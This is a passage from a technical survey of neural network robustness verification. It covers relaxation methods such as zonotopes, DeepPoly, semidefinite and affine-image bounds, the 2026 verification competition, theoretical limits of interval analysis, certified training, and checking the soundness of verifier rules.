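| MNIST, convolutional (34,688) | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 5 s for DeepZ, 50 s for DeepPoly |
| Same network | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | 7 s for DeepZ, 61 s for DeepPoly |
| Same network | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | 17 s for DeepZ, 88 s for DeepPoly |
| MNIST, convolutional (88,500) | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | 133 s for DeepZ, 400 s for DeepPoly |
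| CIFAR-10, convolutional (62,464) | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | 46 s for DeepZ, 331 s for DeepPoly |

DeepPoly was faster and more precise than DeepZ on the fully connected networks. On the convolutional networks it was 3 to 10 times slower, and at small perturbations it proved no more than DeepZ did. Singh and colleagues explain that zonotopes better exploit the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few others.

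The paper states that DeepPoly was always more precise than its competitors, but in one table row DeepZ proved 79% and DeepPoly 78%. DeepZ was also slightly ahead on a smaller MNIST network for pixel changes of up to 0.10, but at 0.12 it proved 53% and DeepPoly 70%. Either tool can be more precise because neither one's enclosure of a ReLU always gives the better bound.

The rows in the table aren't comparable with each other. The convolutional networks were trained with DiffAI, which itself uses abstract interpretation, and this is one reason proofs succeed on them at much larger perturbations. They also ran on a different processor from the fully connected networks.

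### When many cheap cases beat one precise bound

Suppose a precise method needs 100 seconds to compute one bound and a fast method needs 0.01 seconds. With a time limit of 100 seconds, the fast method can compute 10,000 bounds. That is enough to split on 12 neurons in every branch, which takes 8,191 bounds, including those for cases that are later split. If 12 splits per branch are enough for a proof, the fast method finishes in about 82 seconds. The precise method can compute only one bound, and if that bound is slightly too loose, no time is left to split.

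The method with faster-to-compute bounds loses its advantage if the problem needs many splits. With 20 splits in every branch, it would need about 2.1 million bounds, which would take almost six hours. The 20 copies of the two-neuron example were such a problem, and a few joint constraints replaced billions of cases there.

Graphics processors favour the cheap method further because they can bound many cases at once, as in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

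But splitting doesn't make up for every loose enclosure. Singh and colleagues tried to prove that a network recognises a digit 3 at every rotation between −45 and 65 degrees, even when each pixel also changes by up to 0.001.

| Separate ranges of angles | Pieces used to enclose each range | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 s | Not proved |
| 1 | 10,000 | 24 s | Not proved |
| 220 | 1 | 5 min 52 s | Not proved |
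| 220 | 300 | 7 min 59 s | Proved |

Each of the 220 ranges of angles is divided into narrower pieces, which the verifier merges into one box before it analyses the network. The proof needed both the split into 220 ranges and the tighter boxes.

### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly contest in which the organisers run all the tools themselves. In 2026, they scored 13 tools from 11 teams on 30 benchmarks with 3,618 problems. The 2025 contest had 8 teams and 25 benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

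Each problem has its own time limit, such as 20 seconds for a sentence classifier, 116 seconds for the aircraft collision-avoidance networks and 480 seconds for traffic signs. The rules allow six hours per benchmark in total, although the problem limits in two benchmarks add up to more. Teams choose among three rented Amazon machines of equal cost. Ten of the 13 tools ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and an A10G graphics card, and the other three ran on one with 64 virtual processors and no graphics card.

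A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer costs 150, and an undecided problem earns nothing. Finishing early brings no bonus. The organisers then scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points. These were the six highest-ranked tools:

| Place | Tool | Enclosures | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α-β-CROWN | Linear bounds with optimised slopes, plus cutting planes | Branch and bound on a graphics processor, mixed-integer programs for small networks |
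| 2 | Vibecheck | Linear bounds with optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets | Branch and bound on a graphics processor, mixed-integer programs |
| 3 | PyRAT | Several kinds of zonotope | Splits on inputs for small networks and on ReLUs for larger ones |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | Abstraction of the network, with linear programs | Case splits that learn from contradictions, as in Planet |
| 5 | NNV | Star sets, zonotopes | Looser analyses first, then exact ones where possible |
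| 6 | CORA | Zonotopes in large batches | Splits on inputs and neurons at the same time |

A star set is a zonotope with additional linear inequalities on its noise terms, so a verifier has to solve linear programs to find its exact bounds. Vibecheck's developers wrote it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The leading tools combine several kinds of enclosure, and the top three also use branch and bound. None of the descriptions of the 13 tools mentions a semidefinite relaxation. A low-precision tool can still do fairly well. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, finished ninth of the 13. It runs an attack, tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, and gives up if neither yields a proof.

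The ranking reflects benchmark coverage, bugs and tuning as well as precision. Some tools entered all benchmarks, while Bright, in seventh place, entered 11 and supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks. Agate came last partly because a late bug invalidated its counterexamples. NNV's developers adapt its analysis to each benchmark, whereas NeuralSAT's developers report that they don't tune it. In 2025, teams had to finalise their parameters before the organisers published the final test problems, which limits the effect of tuning but doesn't remove it.

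The choice of problems also affects the results. The α-β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose 7 of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. For several of these, it removed images that a plain version of CROWN could already verify. The share of problems a tool solves on such a benchmark is therefore not the share of images it can prove robust.

### Semidefinite relaxations and the exact optimum

The output a of a ReLU with input z is the only number that satisfies a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a(a − z) = 0. The last condition contains products of variables, which a linear program can't express. A semidefinite relaxation treats each product of two values as a separate variable, arranges these variables in a matrix, and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. This means that the square of any weighted sum of the values, computed from the matrix, is never negative.

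This is how the relaxation gets the bound of 2.41 in the two-neuron example. Let s = a₁ + a₂ and d = a₁ − a₂. Adding a₁² = a₁(x₁ + x₂) and a₂² = a₂(x₁ − x₂) and rearranging gives

(s − x₁)² + (d − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

So s − x₁ is at most √2, and since x₁ is at most 1, s is at most 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The relaxation can't give a tighter bound, because some matrix satisfies all its constraints and reaches this value.

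In that matrix, the entry for the product of ReLU(−z₁) and ReLU(−z₂) is about −0.21, although neither factor can be negative. A doubly non-negative relaxation rules this out by writing every z as ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) and requiring the matrix to be positive semidefinite and have no negative entries. Its bound for the example is therefore below 2.41. A stricter condition on the matrix would make the bound exact for every ReLU network, but the problem would then be NP-hard.

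Zhang and colleagues compared these relaxations with exact optima on 100 random ReLU networks with two inputs, ten hidden neurons and one output. The standard semidefinite relaxation left large gaps, while their own doubly non-negative relaxation, (DNN)², matched the exact optimum in 95% of cases. On wider and deeper networks, the standard relaxation became looser, while (DNN)² was exact in all but two cases. These networks were still small and had random weights, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for larger, trained ones.

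A standard solver for the doubly non-negative relaxation ran out of memory on a network with only 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons. (DNN)² avoids storing the full matrix by writing it as YYᵀ, where Y has two columns. For a matrix with 1,000 rows, this reduces the number of variables from 500,500 to 2,000.

But the smaller problem is no longer convex, so the solver may stop at a local minimum above the relaxation's true minimum, which would not be a sound lower bound. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for a separate certificate that the minimum is global. Their solver found the best solution in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape, and their check never certified a wrong one. The check requires solving a semidefinite program as large as the original, so the complete procedure doesn't scale yet. The running times also come from an artificial test with all weights equal to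 1 and a single input point.

### Keeping the shape of a Euclidean ball

Semidefinite relaxations, which represent products of values, are particularly useful for l2 balls because such products can express a Euclidean distance. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) build such constraints into linear bound propagation without solving a full semidefinite program.

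As shown earlier, linear bound propagation can minimise its final linear function over the ball itself. But the lines that enclose the hidden neurons must still be sound on a box of pre-activation values, which may be much larger than the set of values that can occur. Suppose the input ranges over a disc of radius 1 around 0, and two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂. The possible pairs (z₁, z₂) form a thin, tilted ellipse on which z₁ and z₂ differ by at most 0.2, while on the enclosing box they can differ by 2.01.

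SDP-CROWN (2025) also encloses the pairs in an ellipse whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. In this example the ellipse is a disc of radius √2, and z₁ and z₂ can still differ by 2 in the region where the disc and the box overlap. The new method adds the constraint that (z₁, z₂) be the image of a point in the input disc, which restores the limit of 0.2. In later layers, it uses the image of the previous layer's enclosure instead of the input disc, so errors from earlier layers remain.

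The method allows any slopes in the linear bound on the ReLUs and computes an offset that makes the bound sound on the smaller set. The offset is valid if a certain large matrix is positive semidefinite. Checking this exactly would take too long, so the method checks a simpler sufficient condition instead. After a suitable scaling, each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. This loses some precision but keeps the bound sound.

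The table shows the share of images proved robust on five small convolutional networks, with the average time in brackets. The last column counts the images that the network classifies correctly and for which an attack found no counterexample. The two methods with splitting had a time limit of 150 seconds per problem.

| Network and l2 radius | α-CROWN | β-CROWN, with splitting | SDP-CROWN | Affine image | Affine image, with splitting | No counterexample |
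|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training, 0.15 | 3% (2 s) | 29.5% (109 s) | 42% (8 s) | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| MNIST, adversarial training, 0.25 | 0% (2 s) | 2.5% (147 s) | 33% (8 s) | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training, 8/255 | 5% (2 s) | 24% (105 s) | 34.5% (7 s) | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, first adversarially trained network, 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 12.5% (122 s) | 9% (8 s) | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
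| CIFAR-10, second adversarially trained network, 32/255 | 0.5% (3 s) | 12.5% (118 s) | 14.5% (7 s) | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

On every network tested, a single affine-image bound, which is tighter, proved more than β-CROWN did by splitting, and in much less time. This is partly because β-CROWN encloses each layer's pre-activations in a box, which fits an l2 ball poorly. The result therefore doesn't contradict the ranking in the competition, where most perturbation sets are boxes.

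Chiu and colleagues also tested networks trained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a network can stretch the distance between two inputs. On one of these, a convolutional MNIST network, multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers proved 77% of images robust at radius 0.3 in one second. β-CROWN proved none in 150 seconds, and the affine-image method proved 82.5%. On the five networks in the table, multiplying the constants proved no images robust. Testing only networks trained this way would therefore make the crudest method look competitive. The MNIST network trained to have a small constant is also less accurate, classifying 89.5% of images correctly, compared with 98.5% for the two MNIST networks in the table.

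### How large the verified networks are

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Its 18 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. The tools attempted these problems but didn't necessarily solve all of them.

The number of parameters is also a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. Other benchmarks include networks with up to 67 or 68 million parameters, but only two or five inputs can vary, so splitting the input range remains practical. The vision transformers have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and the pixel changes are limited to 1/255. The benchmark's designers made them small and replaced one kind of layer because transformers are hard to verify.

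For l2 balls, Chiu and colleagues report proofs for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network with a small Lipschitz constant and 62,464 hidden neurons, as many as the largest CIFAR-10 network in the 2019 comparison. Their method proved 70.5% of images robust at radius 8/255, compared with 63.5% for SDP-CROWN. Chiu and colleagues also report that full semidefinite programs remain impractical above about 10,000 neurons, while linear bound propagation can handle millions.

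Ladner and colleagues include results for seven-layer convolutional networks trained for provable robustness, with pixel changes limited to an l∞ ball. The verifier α-β-CROWN could run for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network.

| Images and largest pixel change | Version | Classified correctly | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
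| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In the first two rows, the wide network has lower certified accuracy, but it isn't necessarily less robust. If all the timed-out images were robust, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard version. To find out which network is more robust, researchers would need a faster or more precise verifier.

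## When is a coarse enclosure enough, and what can none prove?

We can change the network instead of making the verifier more precise. The same verifier can return very different bounds for two networks that compute the same function, so even a box can be precise enough for a suitable network.

### One function, two networks

Take the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1 and stays at 0 from there on. Two ReLU networks that compute it are

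n₁(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1) and n₂(x) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)).

For x in [0, 2], the true range is [0, 1]. In n₁, the two ReLUs have the intervals [0, 2] and [0, 1], and box analysis combines them into [−1, 2]. In n₂, the inner ReLU has the interval [0, 2], so the outer one receives [−1, 1] and returns [0, 1], which is exact. The input appears only once in n₂ and every step is monotone, so boxes are exact for n₂ on every interval.

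Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that for every continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network n whose box analysis gives the range of f to within δ on every box of allowed inputs. If l and u are the smallest and largest values of f on a box B, box analysis of n on B returns an interval that lies inside [l − δ, u + δ] and contains [l + δ, u − δ].

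If B is a single point, the theorem guarantees that n(x) is within δ of f(x), which is the classical universal approximation theorem. It extends that result by guaranteeing that the same network also has nearly exact box bounds on all larger boxes. So if a classifier is robust by a margin greater than δ, some network close to it can be proved robust using boxes. Baader, Mirman and Vechev conclude that if training doesn't find such a network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed.

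### How the construction works

The proof builds the network in four steps.

1. It cuts the range of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. Each slice records how far f(x) has risen through it, so f is its own minimum plus the sum of the slices.
2. It lays a grid over the inputs, fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points.
3. For a rectangle on the grid, it builds a "bump", a small network that returns 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid points.
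4. For each slice, it adds up the bumps of all rectangles on which f lies above the slice, clips the sum at 1 and multiplies it by δ/2.

If f is clearly above a slice on the whole box B, one of the bumps equals 1 throughout B and the clip removes any excess, so box analysis returns exactly 1 before the multiplication. If f is clearly below the slice, box analysis returns exactly 0. Slices between l and u take both values, 0 and 1, on B. Adding their intervals loses no precision, because these slices are all 0 where f is smallest and all 1 where f is largest. Only the few slices next to l and u can cause an error.

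Baader, Mirman and Vechev illustrate this with f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2], using five slices of height 0.8, so δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], f ranges over [−2, 2], and box analysis of the network returns [−2, 1.2]. This interval leaves out the values of f above 1.2, but it is still sound because it only has to enclose the network's outputs.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to "squashable" activation functions, which include sigmoid, tanh and many others. A function is squashable if it levels off at both ends and never decreases, or if copies of it can be combined into a function that does so. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there. Multiplying the input by a large number turns such a curve into almost a step, and steps are enough to build the bumps.

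The network can be far too large to use, since a grid with steps of 0.1 over the 784 pixels of an MNIST image has 11⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁸¹⁶, points. Wang and colleagues also prove that no efficient method can construct such a network for every function. Such a method could convert any given network into one that suits boxes, and a single box analysis would then give its approximate range. For networks with outputs between 0 and 1, they show that approximating the range to within less than 1/2 is harder than any NP-complete problem, under a standard assumption of complexity theory. This doesn't rule out methods that work well on the functions that occur in practice.

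### Three points that defeat boxes

Suppose a classifier must return a negative number at −2 and 2 and a positive number at 0. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the classifier can be robust at every radius below 1. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that for every ReLU network, whatever its size or shape, box analysis fails to prove robustness at some radius below 1.

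A network f that is robust at all of them changes sign at −1 and 1, so by continuity f(−1) = f(1) = 0. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network takes the same value at two points, the range that box analysis computes on some smaller interval strictly between them includes that value. So for some r < 1, the computed range on [−r, r] includes 0, and the proof fails even though f is positive on the whole interval.

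This seems to contradict the positive theorem, but a small example shows that the two are compatible. For a chosen r between 0 and 1, let

s(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x − r)/(2 − 2r)) and f(x) = 1/2 − s(x) − s(−x).

The function s equals 0 up to r, rises linearly to 1 at 2 − r, and stays at 1 from there. On [−r, r], box analysis gives 0 for both s(x) and s(−x), so f = 1/2. On [2 − r, 2 + r], it gives s(x) = 1 and s(−x) = 0, so f = −1/2, and by symmetry f = −1/2 around −2 as well. Box analysis therefore proves robustness at radius r, and we can choose r as close to 1 as we like.

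The network is robust at every radius below 1, but the box proof only works at radii below (1 + r)/2, which is 0.95 for r = 0.9 and 0.995 for r = 0.99. For any given radius below 1, we can therefore choose r so that the box proof works, but no single network works for all of these radii. The slope of s is 1/(2 − 2r), which is 5 for r = 0.9 and 50 for r = 0.99, so the networks become steeper without limit as r approaches 1.

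Mirman and colleagues argue that their result explains why provably robust networks are less accurate than ordinary ones. The three-point theorem supports this only in part, because it requires proofs at radii arbitrarily close to half the distance between differently labelled points. The theorem doesn't apply to benchmarks whose radius is well below that.

Their theorem about networks with one hidden layer covers fixed radii. Place points 2 apart on a line and alternate their labels. For any radius α up to 1, boxes cannot prove that any such network robustly classifies ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points. For α = 0.5, the limit applies from nine points on. A network with one hidden layer can still classify the points robustly, but the proof needs a more precise enclosure. With a second hidden layer, we can put one step like s in each gap, and boxes can then prove robustness for any number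 of points as long as α is below 1.

The three-point argument also depends on real numbers, because a continuous function must pass through 0 to change sign. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a different result for networks that compute with a computer's finite set of numbers, in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any target function rounded to these numbers, some network has exact box bounds on every box in [−1, 1]ᵈ, where d is the number of inputs. After rescaling, this includes a classifier for the three points, since its output can jump from negative to positive between two neighbouring inputs.

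### Why no network makes the triangle exact for a maximum

A stricter requirement is that the computed bounds be exact on every box, not just close. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) examines which continuous piecewise-linear functions have a ReLU network that meets this requirement. The table gives the paper's answers for functions of one variable, together with earlier results for boxes. "Open" marks questions the paper leaves unanswered.

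| Enclosure | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Yes | Not all | Not all |
| DeepPoly with every slope 0, or every slope 1 | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Joint convex hull of a whole layer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Boxes can't compute the exact range of the convex function |x| on every interval, whichever ReLU network represents it, because |x| takes the same value at x and −x. For example, if |x| is written as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), boxes give the range [0, 2] on [−1, 1] instead of [0, 1]. Triangles give exactly [0, 1] for this network, since their two upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1.

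With two variables, the triangle fails even for the maximum, max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). On the unit square, x₁ − x₂ ranges over [−1, 1], so the upper line of the triangle gives

max(x₁, x₂) ≤ x₂ + (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2.

At x₁ = x₂ = 1 this bound is 3/2, while the true maximum is 1. Baader, Müller and colleagues prove that every other finite ReLU network for the maximum also gives an imprecise bound on some box. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces, so somewhere on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ there is a small square in which every neuron either stays active, stays inactive, or switches exactly on the diagonal. They show that on this square the triangles are no more precise for the whole network than for the single-neuron formula above, so the computed bound is too high by at least half the square's side length.

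The failure is surprising because the maximum is monotone in both inputs, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range. But the theorem allows the error to be less than any chosen δ, as the positive theorem requires, because the small square can be tiny.

### What joint constraints add

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) shows that a stronger relaxation handles the maximum exactly. It encloses the neuron's output c = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) together with both inputs, much like the earlier cuts on a neuron's separate inputs. Since x₁ ≤ 1, it includes the constraint c ≤ 1 − x₂, or x₂ + c ≤ 1. The same relaxation is exact on every other box because the output is a linear function of x₂ and c. Grouping only unstable neurons, as kPoly does, would not help, because this network has just one. For the maximum of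 more than two numbers, we can apply the two-number network repeatedly.

But no convex relaxation that works layer by layer is exact for all networks, even if it computes the convex hull of each complete layer. In an example from Mao and colleagues, both inputs range over [−1, 1] and the first hidden layer computes

u₁ = ReLU(−x₁ − 1.5x₂ − 0.5) and u₂ = ReLU(−x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.5).

The rest of the network returns |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. If both neurons are active, u₁ + u₂ = −2x₁ − 1, which is at most 1, so the output is at least 1. If either neuron is inactive, its term alone equals 1. The true minimum is therefore 1. However, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both reachable, so any convex enclosure contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Scaling up the output weights can make this error arbitrarily large.

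Enclosing several layers jointly doesn't solve this in general. Mao and colleagues study relaxations that take the exact convex hull over any fixed share of the network's consecutive layers, such as 99% of them. They insert many layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no jointly enclosed group covers both the part that produces the reachable points and the part that reacts to (1, 1). The relaxation then makes the same error. Only a hull over all layers at once always gives exact bounds, and computing it amounts to solving the original problem. Similar results hold for sigmoid and tanh, so Mao and colleagues propose calling the single-neuron barrier a "universal convex barrier".

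### Rewriting the network or splitting the input

Mao and colleagues prove that for any ReLU network and any fixed input polytope, there is an equivalent network for which the layer-by-layer hulls give exact bounds. The new network clips the old output to its true range. In the last example, it would output 1 + ReLU(y − 1) instead of y, which leaves the actual outputs unchanged but raises the computed minimum from 0 to 1. We must already know the true range to build this network, so the theorem doesn't provide a verification method.

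Mao and colleagues contrast this result with the impossibility theorem for triangles, but that theorem requires one network to be exact on every box, while the clip works for one input set, chosen in advance. For that set, the clip would make even boxes exact. The maximum is a fairer comparison, because there the stronger relaxation is exact on every box and triangles can't be.

Splitting the input also restores completeness, and it doesn't require knowing the answer beforehand. Layer-by-layer hulls are exact on any part of the input whose image remains a convex polytope after every layer. In the example with u₁ and u₂, three cases are enough to prove that the minimum is 1: the first neuron is inactive, only the first is active, or both are active.

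This condition always holds once every neuron is stable, and it can hold earlier. Mao and colleagues conclude that branch and bound never needs more cases with these hulls than with a single-neuron relaxation, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. Their comparison assumes the search must find exact bounds, while a practical verifier can stop as soon as a bound proves the specification. Each hull also takes much longer to compute, so a proof with fewer cases isn't necessarily faster.

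The theorems differ mainly in what we may know when we choose the network and in how precise the bounds must be.

| Enclosure | When we choose the network | Required bounds | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | After the function and the error δ | Within δ on every box | Yes |
| Box | Before the radius | Correct signs at every radius below 1, for the three points | No |
| Triangle | Before the box | Exact on every box, for the maximum | No |
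| Convex hull of each layer | The network is given | Exact | Not for all networks |
| Convex hull of each layer | After the function and the input set | Exact on that set | Yes |

### Training a network for boxes

Certified training uses gradient descent to search for networks with good bounds. Its simplest form is interval bound propagation (IBP) training.

1. It propagates the box of perturbed images through the network. As *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes, the program stores the centre and width of each interval. A layer with weights W and bias b turns a centre c into Wc + b and a half-width r into |W|r.
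2. From the final box it takes the lowest possible score of the correct class and the highest possible score of every other class.
3. It computes the usual training loss from these pessimistic scores and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

If l is the lowest score of the correct class and uᵢ the highest score of class i, the IBP loss is log(1 + Σ exp(uᵢ − l)), which is at least the ordinary loss on any image in the box. Suppose the correct class has a score in [2, 4] and the only other class has a score in [1, 3]. The loss would be 0.31 with the midpoints, 3 and 2, but it is 1.31 with the pessimistic scores, 2 and 3. The networks n₁ and n₂ have the same ordinary loss because they compute the same function, but their IBP losses can differ, so IBP training can favour n₂.

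The half-width |W|r ignores all cancellation between positive and negative weights. Training therefore pushes the network towards small weights and towards functions that don't rely on cancellation. Baader, Müller and colleagues describe this as strong regularisation that severely reduces standard accuracy, the share of unperturbed images the network classifies correctly.

### Tighter relaxations can train worse networks

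Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that tighter relaxations did not avoid this, even though they overestimate the loss less. They trained the same convolutional MNIST network with each relaxation and measured the share of images proved robust to pixel changes of up to 0.3. The tightness score summarises how many images each relaxation can verify on an ordinarily trained network across a range of perturbation sizes.

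| Relaxation used in training | Tightness score | Images proved robust |
|---|---|---|
| Box (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox, a hybrid of boxes and zonotopes | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN, with boxes for all hidden bounds | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN or DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

With a perfect optimiser, a relaxation that is tighter than another on every network would do at least as well, because it would prove at least as many images robust even with the looser one's best weights. This applies to hBox, which is tighter than boxes. In the experiment hBox did worse, so gradient descent must have found worse weights for it.

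Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes. One is discontinuity, where a tiny change in the weights makes the loss jump. For example, if a ReLU's input ranges over [−1, 0.99], CROWN's area rule picks slope 0, and the lower bound on the output is 0. If the range becomes [−1, 1.01], the rule picks slope 1 and the bound drops to −1. The gradient on one side of the jump contains no information about the loss on the other side. hBox's bounds jump when a neuron becomes unstable, because hBox then replaces the exact relation a = z with the constant bounds 0 and u. If z ranges over [0, 2], the lower bound on a − z is 0, but it falls to −2 as soon as z can be slightly negative.

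The other proposed cause is sensitivity, meaning that small weight changes alter the loss in a strongly non-linear way. DeepZ's slope, u/(u − l), changes continuously, but it depends on the weights through both bounds, and back-substitution multiplies such slopes across layers. Box bounds are continuous and much less sensitive. Jovanović and colleagues report that these properties, together with tightness, can explain the results on several datasets and architectures. They also tried modifying the tighter relaxations, but improving one property often worsened another.

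It is still unknown whether tighter relaxations would train better networks if someone solved the optimisation problem. Baader, Müller and colleagues suspect they would, because tighter relaxations are exact for more functions. Mao and colleagues suggest training with multi-neuron relaxations for the same reason, but leave practical algorithms to future work.

### Combining boxes with attacks

Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst perturbed image that an attack finds. The attack may miss a worse image, so this loss is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss, while the IBP loss is an upper bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that adversarially trained networks keep more standard accuracy but are hard to verify. The best current methods therefore combine the two losses. The combined loss may be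 lower than the true worst-case loss, but this can't lead to a false proof, because a sound verifier checks the network after training.

Melis and colleagues minimise

(1 − α) × distillation loss + α × IBP loss,

where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The distillation loss compares the network's class probabilities on an attacked image with those of a second network, the "teacher", on the original image. The teacher has the same architecture and has already gone through adversarial training. For the gradient, this is equivalent to adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the single correct label. Melis and colleagues report up to 5.4 percentage points more certified accuracy than with an earlier method that makes the network imitate the teacher's internal features instead.

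### The remaining loss of accuracy

Networks trained for provable robustness still lose considerable standard accuracy, and verifiers fail to prove many of their correct predictions robust. In Ladner and colleagues' 2026 results for standard-width CIFAR-10 networks, the verifier proved robustness for 79% of correctly classified images at a perturbation size of 2/255 and 62% at 8/255.

Hwang and colleagues state that networks without robustness guarantees classify over 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The two networks' standard accuracy is about 16 percentage points lower than that at 2/255 and 42 points lower at 8/255. Certified training isn't responsible for the whole gap, because the 99% figure comes from different architectures.

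Progress at the larger perturbation size, 8/255, has been slow. Baader, Mirman and Vechev cite a 2018 network as the best when they wrote, with 49.5% standard accuracy and 32.0% certified accuracy. The 2026 network improves on these by 7.7 and 3.5 percentage points.

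## Is the enclosure still sound once it is implemented?

The earlier soundness proof assumes sound abstract transformers and exact real arithmetic. For zonotopes and linear bounds, designers usually choose each transformer by hand, so they have to prove each one sound separately. Even a transformer that has been proved sound can be unsound in software, because computers round the results of arithmetic.

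### The proof that one rule needs

For an unstable ReLU with one lower and one upper line, the designer has to show that

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for all bounds l < 0 < u and every z from l to u. Testing can't establish this, because there are infinitely many intervals and points. The short argument given earlier does, but only for slopes λ from 0 to 1.

With λ = 1.2 the statement is false. For l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1, the neuron returns 1 but the lower line is at 1.2, so the enclosure leaves out a value that the network produces. One such point makes the rule unsound, and a verifier that uses it may "prove" a false claim.

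Mistakes of this kind do get into print, such as the unsound range in Ranzato and Zanella's paper.

### Checking rules automatically

*ConstraintFlow* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2024) introduced a small programming language for writing such rules. The designer specifies what the verifier stores for each neuron, what the stored data guarantee, and how each operation updates them. DeepPoly takes about 20 lines in this language, whereas existing verification libraries have thousands.

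*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) added ProveSound, which checks a ConstraintFlow rule before anyone applies it to a network. It checks a ReLU rule as follows.

1. It represents the neuron's input z, its output a and all stored bounds by symbols instead of numbers.
2. It assumes that the bounds on z are correct and that a = ReLU(z).
3. It computes the new bounds on a as formulas, following the rule.
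4. It asks Z3, an automatic solver for logical formulas, whether any values satisfy the assumptions but violate the new bounds.

If no such values exist, the rule is sound. Otherwise Z3 returns a counterexample, which for the slope of 1.2 could be l = −1, u = 1 and z = 1.

The check covers networks of any shape because a rule uses data from only a few neurons. ProveSound builds a "symbolic network" of those neurons and adds others only if the rule refers to them. For a weighted sum, it has to limit the number of inputs.

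The number of replacements in back-substitution depends on the network, so the designer has to supply a condition that should hold after every replacement. For a lower bound, the condition is that the current expression never exceeds the neuron's value. ProveSound checks this condition and then relies on it. If a rule calls an external solver to minimise something, ProveSound can't examine the solver, so it assumes that the solver's answer is a correct lower bound.

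Translating a checked rule into a fast program can introduce errors. A rule describes one neuron, but efficient software processes whole layers as arrays. Multiplying a list of n numbers by an n × n table, for example, can mean scaling the rows or scaling the columns. Both versions run without an error message, but only one matches the rule.

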